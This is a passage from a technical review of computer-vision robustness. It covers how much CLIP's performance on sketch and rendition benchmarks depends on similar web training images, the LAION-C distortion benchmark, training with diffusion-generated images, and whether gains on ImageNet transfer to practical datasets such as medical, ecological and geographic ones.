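| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

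CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points, to 44.8%, when the training images most similar to the test sketches were removed. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

This rules out memorising near-copies as the main cause. It doesn't show that CLIP can handle an unfamiliar style, because the method deleted only about 4% of the training images. Deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog might leave millions of other sketches, perhaps including less similar dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and in 2023 doubted that anyone could separate all sketches from all other images cleanly enough to run a better test.

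### Removing a whole style

A year later, some of the same researchers set out to remove every rendition from LAION, meaning every sketch, painting, cartoon or similar picture (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

One person sorted 19,000 LAION images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether they preserved fine surface texture. The team trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted in a check were of the right kind. At this strict setting, at least 7.9% of LAION's deduplicated images are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. At the ordinary setting, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%. At least 6.4% of the images left after all the deletions in the earlier experiment were renditions.

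The strict classifiers produced one set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. The team then trained CLIP models on sets of equal size with different contents. In the table, "photographs" is the average over ImageNet's validation set and four other test sets, including ObjectNet. "Renditions" is the average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five test sets of paintings, clip art and drawings.

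| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by almost half, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Some of the test sets contain images of the wrong kind, and with these images removed, the model trained only on photographs had an accuracy of just 17.8% on renditions.

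The two training sets could differ in more than style, because the researchers didn't control which objects appeared in them and the strict filter also discarded the ambiguous images, which make up most of LAION. But if the photograph-only set lacked some kinds of object, its model should also have done worse on photographs of those objects. It didn't, so missing styles are the more likely cause.

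Another limit is that these models were small by current standards, and the experiment didn't test whether larger networks might transfer better from photographs to drawings. The relative loss was about the same for every training set from 4 to 57 million images. This suggests that adding more photographs won't close the gap, and it strengthens Fang and colleagues' case against dataset size at scales well above ImageNet's.

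The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because CLIP needs some sketches in its training data, but not an image that closely resembles the test sketch. Perhaps it learns how sketching changes the look of objects in general and combines this with what it knows about a particular object from photographs. Photographs do seem to help in this way, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A stricter test would be to remove only the sketches of dogs from the training data and check whether the model still recognised a sketched dog.

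### Is ImageNet-Sketch still a shifted test?

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test how well a model trained on ImageNet handles distribution shift. They mostly don't test this for a model trained on unfiltered web data, because that data already includes similar images. A high score from such a model shows that it recognises drawings, but not that it would recognise objects in a style missing from its training data.

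Whether a CLIP model's ability to recognise drawings counts as generalisation matters to someone who uses its ImageNet-Sketch score to predict how it will do on, say, thermal images. The score is poor evidence for that unless thermal images are also common on the web. Someone who only wants software that recognises drawings has no reason to care, because training on web data provides that ability either way.

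The same argument is harder to make for ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Removing the renditions didn't reduce CLIP's effective robustness on photographs, so drawings can't explain it. The photographs in LAION may be varied enough to teach more general features, or they may include many objects in unusual poses like those in ObjectNet. Deleting the closest matches to ObjectNet had no clear effect on accuracy, but it removed only 266,000 images. The experiment that settled the question for drawings would be difficult to repeat here, because it would be hard to train a classifier to find every photograph with an unusual pose.

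### Links that hold across the whole web

Broader training data help against a spurious cue only if they contain enough exceptions to it. People mostly photograph gulls near water, so most pictures in a gull collection will include water, however large the collection is.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto matching and mismatched backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP hadn't trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from its web images.

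CounterAnimal tests the same thing with real photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and separates photos with common backgrounds from those with uncommon ones, such as grass behind a polar bear. All the CLIP models examined in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) scored more than 5 points lower on the uncommon backgrounds. One trained on DataComp's data lost about 10 points, so filtering the data for high ImageNet accuracy evidently didn't remove the problem.

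Researchers dispute how much of this loss comes from the background. Isolating the animal from its surroundings left the gap almost unchanged for the DataComp model and one other, though it should have helped if the background had caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors to other differences between the two groups of pictures, such as the angle, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may well be further away or partly turned. Some of the labels are also wrong. The gap is therefore a better measure of the difficulty of unusual photographs in general than of reliance on backgrounds.

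CounterAnimal also can't show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than other models do, because it was designed to challenge CLIP. This puts CLIP at a disadvantage much like ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A.

*From What to How* (2025) used other cues and found better results for CLIP. It tested whether models could tell real members of a class from pictures of a misleading cue, including 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP did this better than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But CLIP was much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained misleading text. These errors come from classifying by name, and a wider range of images wouldn't necessarily fix them.

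### LAION-C: distortions absent from the web

Drawings are common on the web, and so are blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer a shifted test for web-trained models either. They built a replacement from six distortions strange enough to be rare online:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
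- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The images come from ImageNet's validation set and are sorted into 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "chair", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. There are about 131,000 test images. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a class.

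The next table gives accuracy averaged over all strengths. The ImageNet column uses the ordinary 1,000 classes, and the two vision transformers called ViT-B are similar in size.

| | ImageNet | LAION-C | Mosaic only | Checkerboard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-H, first trained as CLIP on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% | 45.2% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
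| ViT-B/32, first trained as CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% |

The best models beat the best person overall, which is some evidence that modern networks can handle distortions they weren't trained on. But web data don't seem to be the deciding factor. The two ViT-B networks are equally accurate on ImageNet, yet the one pretrained on labelled ImageNet-21k images scores 10.7 points higher on LAION-C than the one pretrained on LAION. The networks also divide images into patches of different sizes, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that training on web data makes networks generally resistant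 to unusual images.

Models that outperform people may still recognise objects in a different way. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models then use whatever background is still visible. They suggest that some of these models may also benefit from having practised filling in hidden parts of pictures during training, which would again be a form of familiarity.

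Another of their experiments shows how much familiarity with a distortion can raise accuracy. They trained the ViT-H network further on ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. A high LAION-C score after training on its distortions would show very little about robustness, and a web-trained model's score on ImageNet-Sketch should be interpreted with the same caution.

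The evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to web-trained models is reasonable but indirect. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 compared with 40). The team also points out that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because an object hidden under stickers is hard to recognise no matter how many such pictures a model has trained on.

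The 2024 comparison also found that CLIP does no better on ImageNet-C than its ordinary accuracy predicts, which complicates the idea that familiarity is enough. If blur and noise are common in web images, CLIP should have an advantage on this test. Such images may be too rare in the training data, or their captions too uninformative, to help much. Finding a few examples of a distortion in LAION therefore doesn't show that a test of that distortion has become easy.

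### Multimodal language models

GPT-4o scores about as well on LAION-C as the best person, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as the average person. Both models were released in 2024. They score below EVA-02, which, unlike them, had further training on ImageNet. There seem to be no comparable scores for multimodal language models from 2025 and 2026, so the table shows how an earlier generation did.

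In more recent evidence on renditions, multimodal language models lost much less accuracy than EfficientNetV2 on the toys and drawings that Volkov and colleagues marked in ImageNet's validation set. We would expect this if the newer models had trained on many drawings, but outsiders can't count the drawings in the training data or check which of the unusual images in a public test set now resemble images in that data.

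## Generated images: adding synthetic training data

Collecting broader data works only if the missing pictures already exist and someone can find them. If a training set has too few chairs lying on their sides, an image generator could make some, and the prompt would also supply the label. ImageNet-D used pictures generated this way to test models, but they can also be used for training.

### How a diffusion model supplies labelled images

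Text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, learn by removing noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a captioned image *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

As the step number *t* rises, *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and noise gradually replaces the picture. A network learns to predict the noise ε from *x*ₜ, *t* and the caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps.

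Generators usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt. They predict the noise with and without it, and combine the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε(without prompt) + *g* · [ε(with prompt) − ε(without prompt)]

A high guidance scale *g* gives clean, typical pictures, and a low one gives more varied ones. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) lowered *g* from Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 to 2.0 and got more diverse images of slightly lower visual quality. Variety matters because ImageNet already has many typical pictures of objects such as teapots.

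A generated image takes its label from the class named in the prompt, but the image may not show that class. When Sariyildiz and colleagues prompted an image generator with "papillon", which in ImageNet is a breed of dog, they got butterflies. Adding the parent class from WordNet, "toy spaniel", to the prompt fixed this. They also prompted for each class inside 365 kinds of scene, and some of the resulting pictures left out the object.

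Generated images can replace real ones, for example when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its scans. They can also be added to a set of real images. A generator can also edit a real photograph to vary its background or style. These uses need separate evidence, because images too poor to replace photographs may still be useful when added to them.

### Replacing real images

Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1.28 million generated images, as many as in ImageNet's training set. The classifier's top five guesses included the right class for 70.3% of real validation images. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the figure was 91.7%.

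In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) trained Imagen further on ImageNet's own photographs before using it to generate training images. A ResNet-50 trained only on the generated images reached 69.2% top-1 and 88.1% top-5 accuracy, compared with 73.1% and 91.5% for one trained in the same way on real images. This gap is much smaller than the one Sariyildiz and colleagues found, but the two studies used different generators and training recipes, so the further training of Imagen may not explain the whole improvement. The method also still needs the real photographs to train Imagen.

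More recently, a classifier trained on generated images outscored one trained on real images in one comparison. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained a generator on the 130,000 images of ImageNet-100. Instead of text, they prompted it with a numerical description of a real training image, produced by the network DINOv2. A ResNet-50 trained on the real images scored 77.3%. One trained on 130,000 generated images scored 69.4%, and one trained on four times as many scored 79.3%.

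That comparison used real images without strong augmentation. With Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, the real images gave 81.6%. DINOv2 had also learned from images outside ImageNet-100, so the generated images drew on more than that dataset. The result shows that generated images can provide most of the information a classifier needs, but training on the real images with Mixup still works better for anyone who has them.

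### Adding generated images to real ones

Azizi and colleagues also added 1.2 million generated images to ImageNet's real ones. All the networks they tested improved, though stronger networks tended to gain less. ResNet-50 rose from 76.4% to 78.2%, and DeiT-L, a large vision transformer, from 82.2% to 83.1%. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for a ResNet that already scored 82.8%.

Adding still more generated images made ResNet-50 worse. The table gives its accuracy when Imagen produced the images at its highest resolution.

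| Generated images added to 1.2 million real ones | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4% |
| 1.2 million | 78.1% |
| 2.4 million | 77.5% |
| 3.6 million | 76.8% |
| 4.8 million | 76.3% |
| 10.8 million | 73.7% |

Azizi and colleagues suggest that the generator may be biased. As generated images come to outnumber real ones, the classifier would increasingly learn the features of generated images rather than real photographs. At 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising as generated images were added, up to 10.8 million, perhaps because many of the generator's mistakes don't show at that resolution.

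The gain over good conventional augmentation is less clear. When Karthikeyan and colleagues added 260,000 generated images to ImageNet-100, accuracy reached 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for Mixup. That is a difference of 32 out of 5,000 validation images, which could be due to chance.

### Editing real images

A generator can edit a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise, guided by a prompt. A little noise changes only the details, while a lot lets the generator redraw most of the scene. Unlike pasting a cut-out object onto a new background, this method can change the lighting and the object itself, so it may damage the features that define the object's class.

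Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, used real photographs as a looser guide for generating images. Their best method used CLIP to turn two images of the same class into lists of numbers, spliced the lists together, randomly blanked part of the result, and gave it to the image generator along with the class name. They tested this on ImageNet-LT, a 115,800-image subset of ImageNet in which some classes have only five images. They generated about 1.16 million more images to bring every class up to 1,280.

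In a trial on 90 of the classes, splicing and blanking raised accuracy by about 4 points over generating from a single unaltered photograph, and by about 8 points on the rarest classes. So more varied generated images improve accuracy, especially for classes with few real images.

### Do generated images help with shifted tests?

In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) proposed using generated datasets to make classifiers more robust. Like Sariyildiz and colleagues, they used Stable Diffusion without training it further on ImageNet. Azizi and colleagues note that such images had not improved accuracy on the ordinary validation set, so the case for using them would have to be that they improve accuracy on shifted images.

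Sariyildiz and colleagues report that their models score below models trained on real images, but that the gap is smaller on shifted tests than on ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a hard enough test narrows the gap between any two models. Suppose a shift cuts each model's odds of a correct answer to a tenth of what they were. Models with 80% and 60% ordinary accuracy would then score about 29% and 13%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16 even though neither has any effective robustness.

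Generated images could still help with particular shifts. Stable Diffusion tended to draw the class "pirate ship" as an illustration. Such images are poor substitutes for photographs, but they might help a network recognise the renditions in ImageNet-R, just as drawings on the web help CLIP. The larger comparisons of generated and real data don't show whether this works, because they mostly measure accuracy on ordinary test images.

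### The comparison with retrieved images

An image generator learns from existing images, so any benefit of training on its output might come from those images and not from the generator. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that a fair test compares generated images with relevant real images from the generator's own training set. Earlier studies had often compared images generated for a particular task with a general collection of real ones, which does not separate the effect of generating images from the effect of choosing relevant ones.

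They could test this because Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on a public collection, LAION-2B, with 2 billion captioned images:

1. To get generated images, they had a language model write captions for each class and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion.
2. To get real images, they searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions that CLIP rated as close to it. They removed copies of test images.
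3. From each source, they kept the 30% of images per class that CLIP judged the best match for the label.
4. They trained a CLIP model further on one set or the other, and tested it on five benchmarks, including ImageNet.

With the same number of images, training on retrieved images worked as well as or better than training on generated ones on every benchmark. The clearest difference was on a test of recognizing aircraft models. The table gives accuracy after fitting a new last layer on the benchmark's own training images.

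| Further training on | Aircraft accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated images | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved images | 82.7% |

Training on 500,000 generated images matched training on 15,000 retrieved ones, at about 72% accuracy. Even then, the model trained on retrieved images was much better at naming aircraft without a new last layer, at 39.5% compared with 28.9%. Based on the team's figures for generation time, producing enough images to have 500,000 left after filtering would take roughly 1,300 hours on a high-end graphics processor. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy when the model classified from class names alone, while retrieved ones raised it.

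The result is more striking because the CLIP model had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images weren't new to it. Removing near-copies of the benchmarks' training images made little difference, so leakage from those images doesn't explain the result either.

Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong number of engines or wheels. To separate the effects of such errors from those of slight blurring and other traces of the generator, Geng and colleagues passed the retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion, which added the traces but kept most of the content. Even slight alteration lowered accuracy on aircraft, but it did little harm on ImageNet until it was fairly strong. Moderately altered photographs were still better training data than fully generated images, so both the traces and the content errors seem to matter.

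Filtering with CLIP doesn't reliably catch the content errors. CLIP gave some obviously wrong pictures of flutes higher scores than most real ones. Learning which images help may be a more promising approach. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, trained a second network to weight training images by their effect on validation accuracy. This gained an average of 5.5 points over weighting all the images equally.

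The retrieval experiment is strong evidence against generating ordinary pictures of things that are common online, but weaker evidence against generating unusual ones. A generator may be able to put a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting that no picture in the searched collection shows. Geng and colleagues suggest trying this next. They didn't compare robustness. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data, which few companies publish, and in specialised fields the web may have little to retrieve. Geng and colleagues cite work on medical images in which a generator adapted to real scans produced better training data than images retrieved from LAION.

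### How many generated images equal one real image?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated how many generated images would improve accuracy as much as a given number of extra real ones. To do this, they trained classifiers on different mixtures of real and generated images and fitted a curve to the accuracies.

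The answer depends on what the generator learned from. A closed-set generator trains only on the images the classifier already has, while an open-set generator has also learned from outside data. With *B* real images to start with, *R* extra real images, and *G* generated images that would replace those extra ones, the formulas for ImageNet-100 are

closed-set: *G*/*B* ≈ 0.94^(*B*/13,000) × (37.84^(*R*/*B*) − 1)

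open-set: *G*/*B* ≈ 1.51^(*B*/13,000) × (1.68^(*R*/*B*) − 1)

Suppose someone has 26,000 photographs and wants the benefit of 13,000 more. Then *B*/13,000 is 2 and *R*/*B* is 0.5. For the closed-set generator, *G*/*B* is 0.884 × 5.15, or 4.55. That is about 118,000 generated images, or 9 for each extra photograph they replace. For the open-set generator, Stable Diffusion 3, *G*/*B* is 2.28 × 0.296, or 0.675. That is about 17,600 generated images, or 1.4 for each extra photograph. The next table gives results for other amounts.

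| Extra real images to replace | Closed-set images needed | Per real image | Open-set images needed | Per real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 10,100 | 3.9 | 3,200 | 1.2 |
| 13,000 | 118,000 | 9.1 | 17,600 | 1.4 |
| 26,000 | 846,000 | 33 | 40,300 | 1.6 |

The closed-set rate worsens quickly, probably because the images are too alike. On a measure of variety within classes, real images scored 2.09 and closed-set ones 1.17. Closed-set images still improved the classifiers even though their generator had no outside information, so generated images can bring some benefit of their own, perhaps by acting as a more elaborate kind of augmentation. Geng and colleagues' objection still stands despite the better open-set rate, because the study didn't compare open-set images with ones retrieved from the generator's training data.

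These formulas are rough summaries of particular experiments. The ones for ImageNet-100 are based on only two starting sizes, 6,500 and 26,000 images. For all 1.28 million ImageNet images, the first factor in the open-set formula would be about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is absurd. The closed-set formula for CIFAR-10 contradicts the study's conclusion that replacing real images always takes a larger number of generated ones, because it implies that, starting from 25,000 images, about 20,000 generated images could replace another 25,000 real ones. The number of generated images needed to replace each real one also depends on the task, since Geng and colleagues needed about 33 generated aircraft images for each retrieved one.

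### Telling real from generated images

Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10's real images from generated ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk found that real and generated images could be separated nearly perfectly with much newer generators too (*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, 2026). They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a model caption them, and gave the captions to four generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

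Their theory explains why such differences might matter. Suppose no kind of image is more than *K* times as common in the real world as among the generated images, and that the correct label depends only on the image. Then

excess error on real images ≤ *K* × excess error on generated images

where excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. If *K* is 5, a classifier within 1 point of the best on generated images is within 5 points on real ones. But if the generator never produces some kind of real image, no finite *K* exists. A classifier could then be right on every generated image and wrong on all the real images the generator misses, and no amount of testing on generated images would reveal it.

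Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real ones with the labels swapped. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images but reached 99.25% on real ones. This adds little evidence, because any network that can tell the two kinds of image apart can also learn to reverse its answers for one of them, and ordinary training doesn't push it to do so. When the team trained 90 different networks on generated images alone, those that did better on generated test images also tended to do better on real ones. For Qwen-Image, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real ones.

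Generated images can still be useful for training even if a network can tell them from real ones. The network may be detecting a faint pattern in the pixels that is unrelated to whether the image shows a bear. Wang and colleagues found that the features of real and generated images largely overlapped in an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The theory also restores a guarantee if the classifier's outputs and the true labels change only gradually between similar images, and if real images lie close enough to generated ones that the classifier gets right. Near-perfect separation also doesn't prove that a generator misses part of the real world, because a network can make only a few errors even when real and generated images overlap somewhat.

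Developers need real photographs to test a model trained on generated ones. They should also avoid giving some classes mostly generated images and others mostly real ones. Filling up the rare classes of ImageNet-LT with generated images does this, so a network could learn to treat the generator's traces as a sign of a rare class. It might then miss rare objects in real photographs, which lack those traces. Spreading the generated images evenly over all classes would remove that cue but leave the classes unbalanced.

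## Usefulness: whether the gains reach practical tasks

Most of the shifted test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, measure how well a model recognizes ImageNet's own classes in different pictures. Few people need a model to do that. For example, a clinic may want to grade eye disease, and a farmer may want to know what is wrong with a leaf.

Usefulness is how well a model performs a practical task, judged by that task's measure of success. It differs from robustness partly because users normally train a model further on their own images and classes, whereas robustness tests usually apply it as it is. Further training can fix a weakness that a robustness test would expose, and a model that recognizes objects in sketches well may be no better at grading disease in retinal images.

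### Transfer to standard datasets

Transfer learning means reusing a trained network on a new task. The user can keep the network fixed and fit only a new last layer, or fine-tune it by training all its layers further. The user can also take only the network's design, called its architecture, and train it from scratch.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures. They kept the networks fixed, fine-tuned them, or trained them from scratch. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 for fixed networks and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones. For networks trained from scratch it was only 0.55, but it rose to 0.86 on the larger datasets.

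These correlations use an average over 12 datasets, so the ranking on any one dataset is less predictable. The 0.99 correlation also depended on training every network the same way. When the team used publicly available networks instead, the correlation for fixed networks was low and not statistically significant. Four training settings, including label smoothing and dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but changed average transfer accuracy about as much as switching from the worst ImageNet network to the best. These settings mattered much less when the networks were fine-tuned.

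### Transfer to application datasets

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets of images collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, and tuned the training settings extensively for each.

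Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better, but the trend mostly disappeared among networks above 70% accuracy. The table covers these networks and puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Measure | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | F1 score | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | Accuracy | 1.1 | 0.17 |
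| Detecting melanoma | Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Accuracy | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The F1 score penalises both missed proteins and false alarms. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Weighted kappa measures how much a model agrees with clinicians beyond what chance would produce, and penalises errors more when they are further from the right grade.

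A flat trend can mean that a task is too easy rather than that progress failed to transfer. On the satellite images, every network above 60% ImageNet accuracy scored over 98.5%, so there was little left to gain. The eye scans are a better example of failed transfer. The winners of a public contest on that dataset reached a kappa of 0.936, well above any of the team's networks, so improvement was possible but didn't come from better ImageNet architectures.

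The conclusion also depends on the measure. The trend for melanoma was stronger when Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy. But only 8.8% of those images show a melanoma, so a program that labels every image harmless would be 91.2% accurate but useless to a dermatologist.

### Why the two studies disagree

The range of models doesn't explain the disagreement, since all the networks in the 2018 study also scored above 70%. Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier test on CIFAR-10 with their own training procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the procedure wasn't the cause. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the small number of classes in their datasets is unlikely to be the cause either. They also ruled out training set size, which was similar in both studies, and the number of parameters in a network, which didn't predict its results.

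They think the source of the images matters most. Pictures from the web resemble each other even when their subjects differ. The application datasets are also further from ImageNet than the earlier 12 are, by a standard measure of distance between image collections.

A dataset's distance from ImageNet doesn't fully explain how much it gains from better ImageNet models. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet yet benefited most, while cassava leaf images, which are ordinary photographs of plants, hardly benefited. The amount of room for improvement may also matter, but six datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. The flattening seems to extend beyond these datasets, because the 2025 comparison on ecology tasks also found that ImageNet accuracy stopped predicting results once it passed about 75%.

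### What improved the application results

On the eye scans, stronger changes of colour and geometry during training raised kappa by about 0.03. Also using larger input images and adding 88,702 scans from an earlier contest brought ResNet-50's kappa to 0.896. The much deeper ResNet-152 reached only 0.890 with the same changes.

Fang and colleagues also compared augmentation recipes on the eye scans and the camera-trap photographs. Pre-training ResNet-50 with either AugMix or RandAugment raised its ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment improved the results on the two applications, so an augmentation recipe needs testing on the application too. Using RandAugment during fine-tuning usually helped further, but it didn't significantly help two small vision transformers, which had already been trained with it on ImageNet.

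Broader pre-training had mixed effects. A large CLIP model that takes high-resolution images beat all the earlier networks after fine-tuning. Among models with the same architecture, however, CLIP's web data helped on the animal, protein and cassava datasets but not consistently on the other three.

The camera-trap test used new photographs from the same locations as the training images. An ecologist who moves the cameras will get images that differ from the training set, and often has few labelled images from the new locations. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this situation on wildlife photographs from new cameras and tissue slides from new hospitals. With small training sets, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels did better on both than a CLIP model of the same size, although CLIP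 was more robust to distribution shifts from ImageNet.

Whether a method for improving robustness helped could also depend on the amount of training data. On the tissue slides, several methods often helped when the network trained on all 302,436 images but failed when it trained on about 3,000 or 15,000. This is a problem for small laboratories, which would benefit most from a ready-made method but have the fewest images for testing it.

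### ImageNot: the same ranking on different classes

Perhaps the architectures that won on ImageNet suit its particular classes and clean pictures, and a different benchmark would have favoured others. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it.

The dataset has 1,000 classes, each a WordNet noun that isn't an ImageNet class, such as "cleats" or "batter". Each class has 1,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned web images. RoBERTa, a text-only language model, was used to find captions close to each noun's definition. No annotator checked the images, so many labels are wrong.

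They then trained nine architectures from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. They fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget, because knowing the expected order could have tempted them to keep adjusting the settings until that order appeared.

The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had found that rankings barely changed on ImageNetV2, but that test set had the same classes as ImageNet, and the models they tested were trained on ImageNet. Here both the classes and the training images were new.

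The relative gains matched as well. AlexNet scored 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, and EfficientNetV2, the best of the nine, scored 85% and about 60%. Dividing the best score by AlexNet's gives

ImageNet: 0.85 / 0.57 ≈ 1.49, ImageNot: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50

Absolute accuracy didn't carry over from ImageNet to ImageNot. EfficientNetV2 scored 60% on ImageNot, about 25 points lower than on ImageNet. The 60% isn't a good estimate of how well the network recognises these objects, because so many of the test labels are wrong.

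Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that ImageNot could have supported much the same progress as ImageNet, and that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. The evidence is good for the nine architectures they tested, and it shows that the success of these architectures didn't depend on ImageNet's particular classes. But all nine became popular after doing well on ImageNet. A design that failed on ImageNet would probably have been abandoned even if it would have done well on ImageNot, so the experiment doesn't show that another benchmark would have led researchers to the same architectures.

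ImageNot's preserved model order is also compatible with the flat trends on application datasets. The dataset's images come from the web too, and its training set is much larger than those of most applications. The models tested on it range from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2, and across that range, better ImageNet models usually did better on the application datasets too. The disagreement is about choosing between good models, and the order of nine milestone models offers less guidance there. When the team trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

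Noisy labels did more harm to training than to the ranking of models. When only the last layer was retrained, networks pre-trained on ImageNet transferred to CIFAR-10 notably better than those pre-trained on the noisily labeled ImageNot.

### Household objects in different regions

Geography is a good test of usefulness because people everywhere own spices and waste containers, but these look different from place to place. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *GeoDE* that images collected from the web typically come from Europe and North America. Their dataset, also called GeoDE, has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. Dollar Street, a similar dataset, has about 38,000 images of 96 kinds of household object from 54 countries, grouped into four regions. In both, people photographed and labelled the objects themselves.

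Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 models on both datasets by matching their classes to ImageNet's. With *P*ᵢ for a model's accuracy in region *i*, they define

regional gap = max |*P*ᵢ − *P*ⱼ|, taken over all pairs of regions

In practice they compared Europe, where models did best, with Africa, where they did worst.

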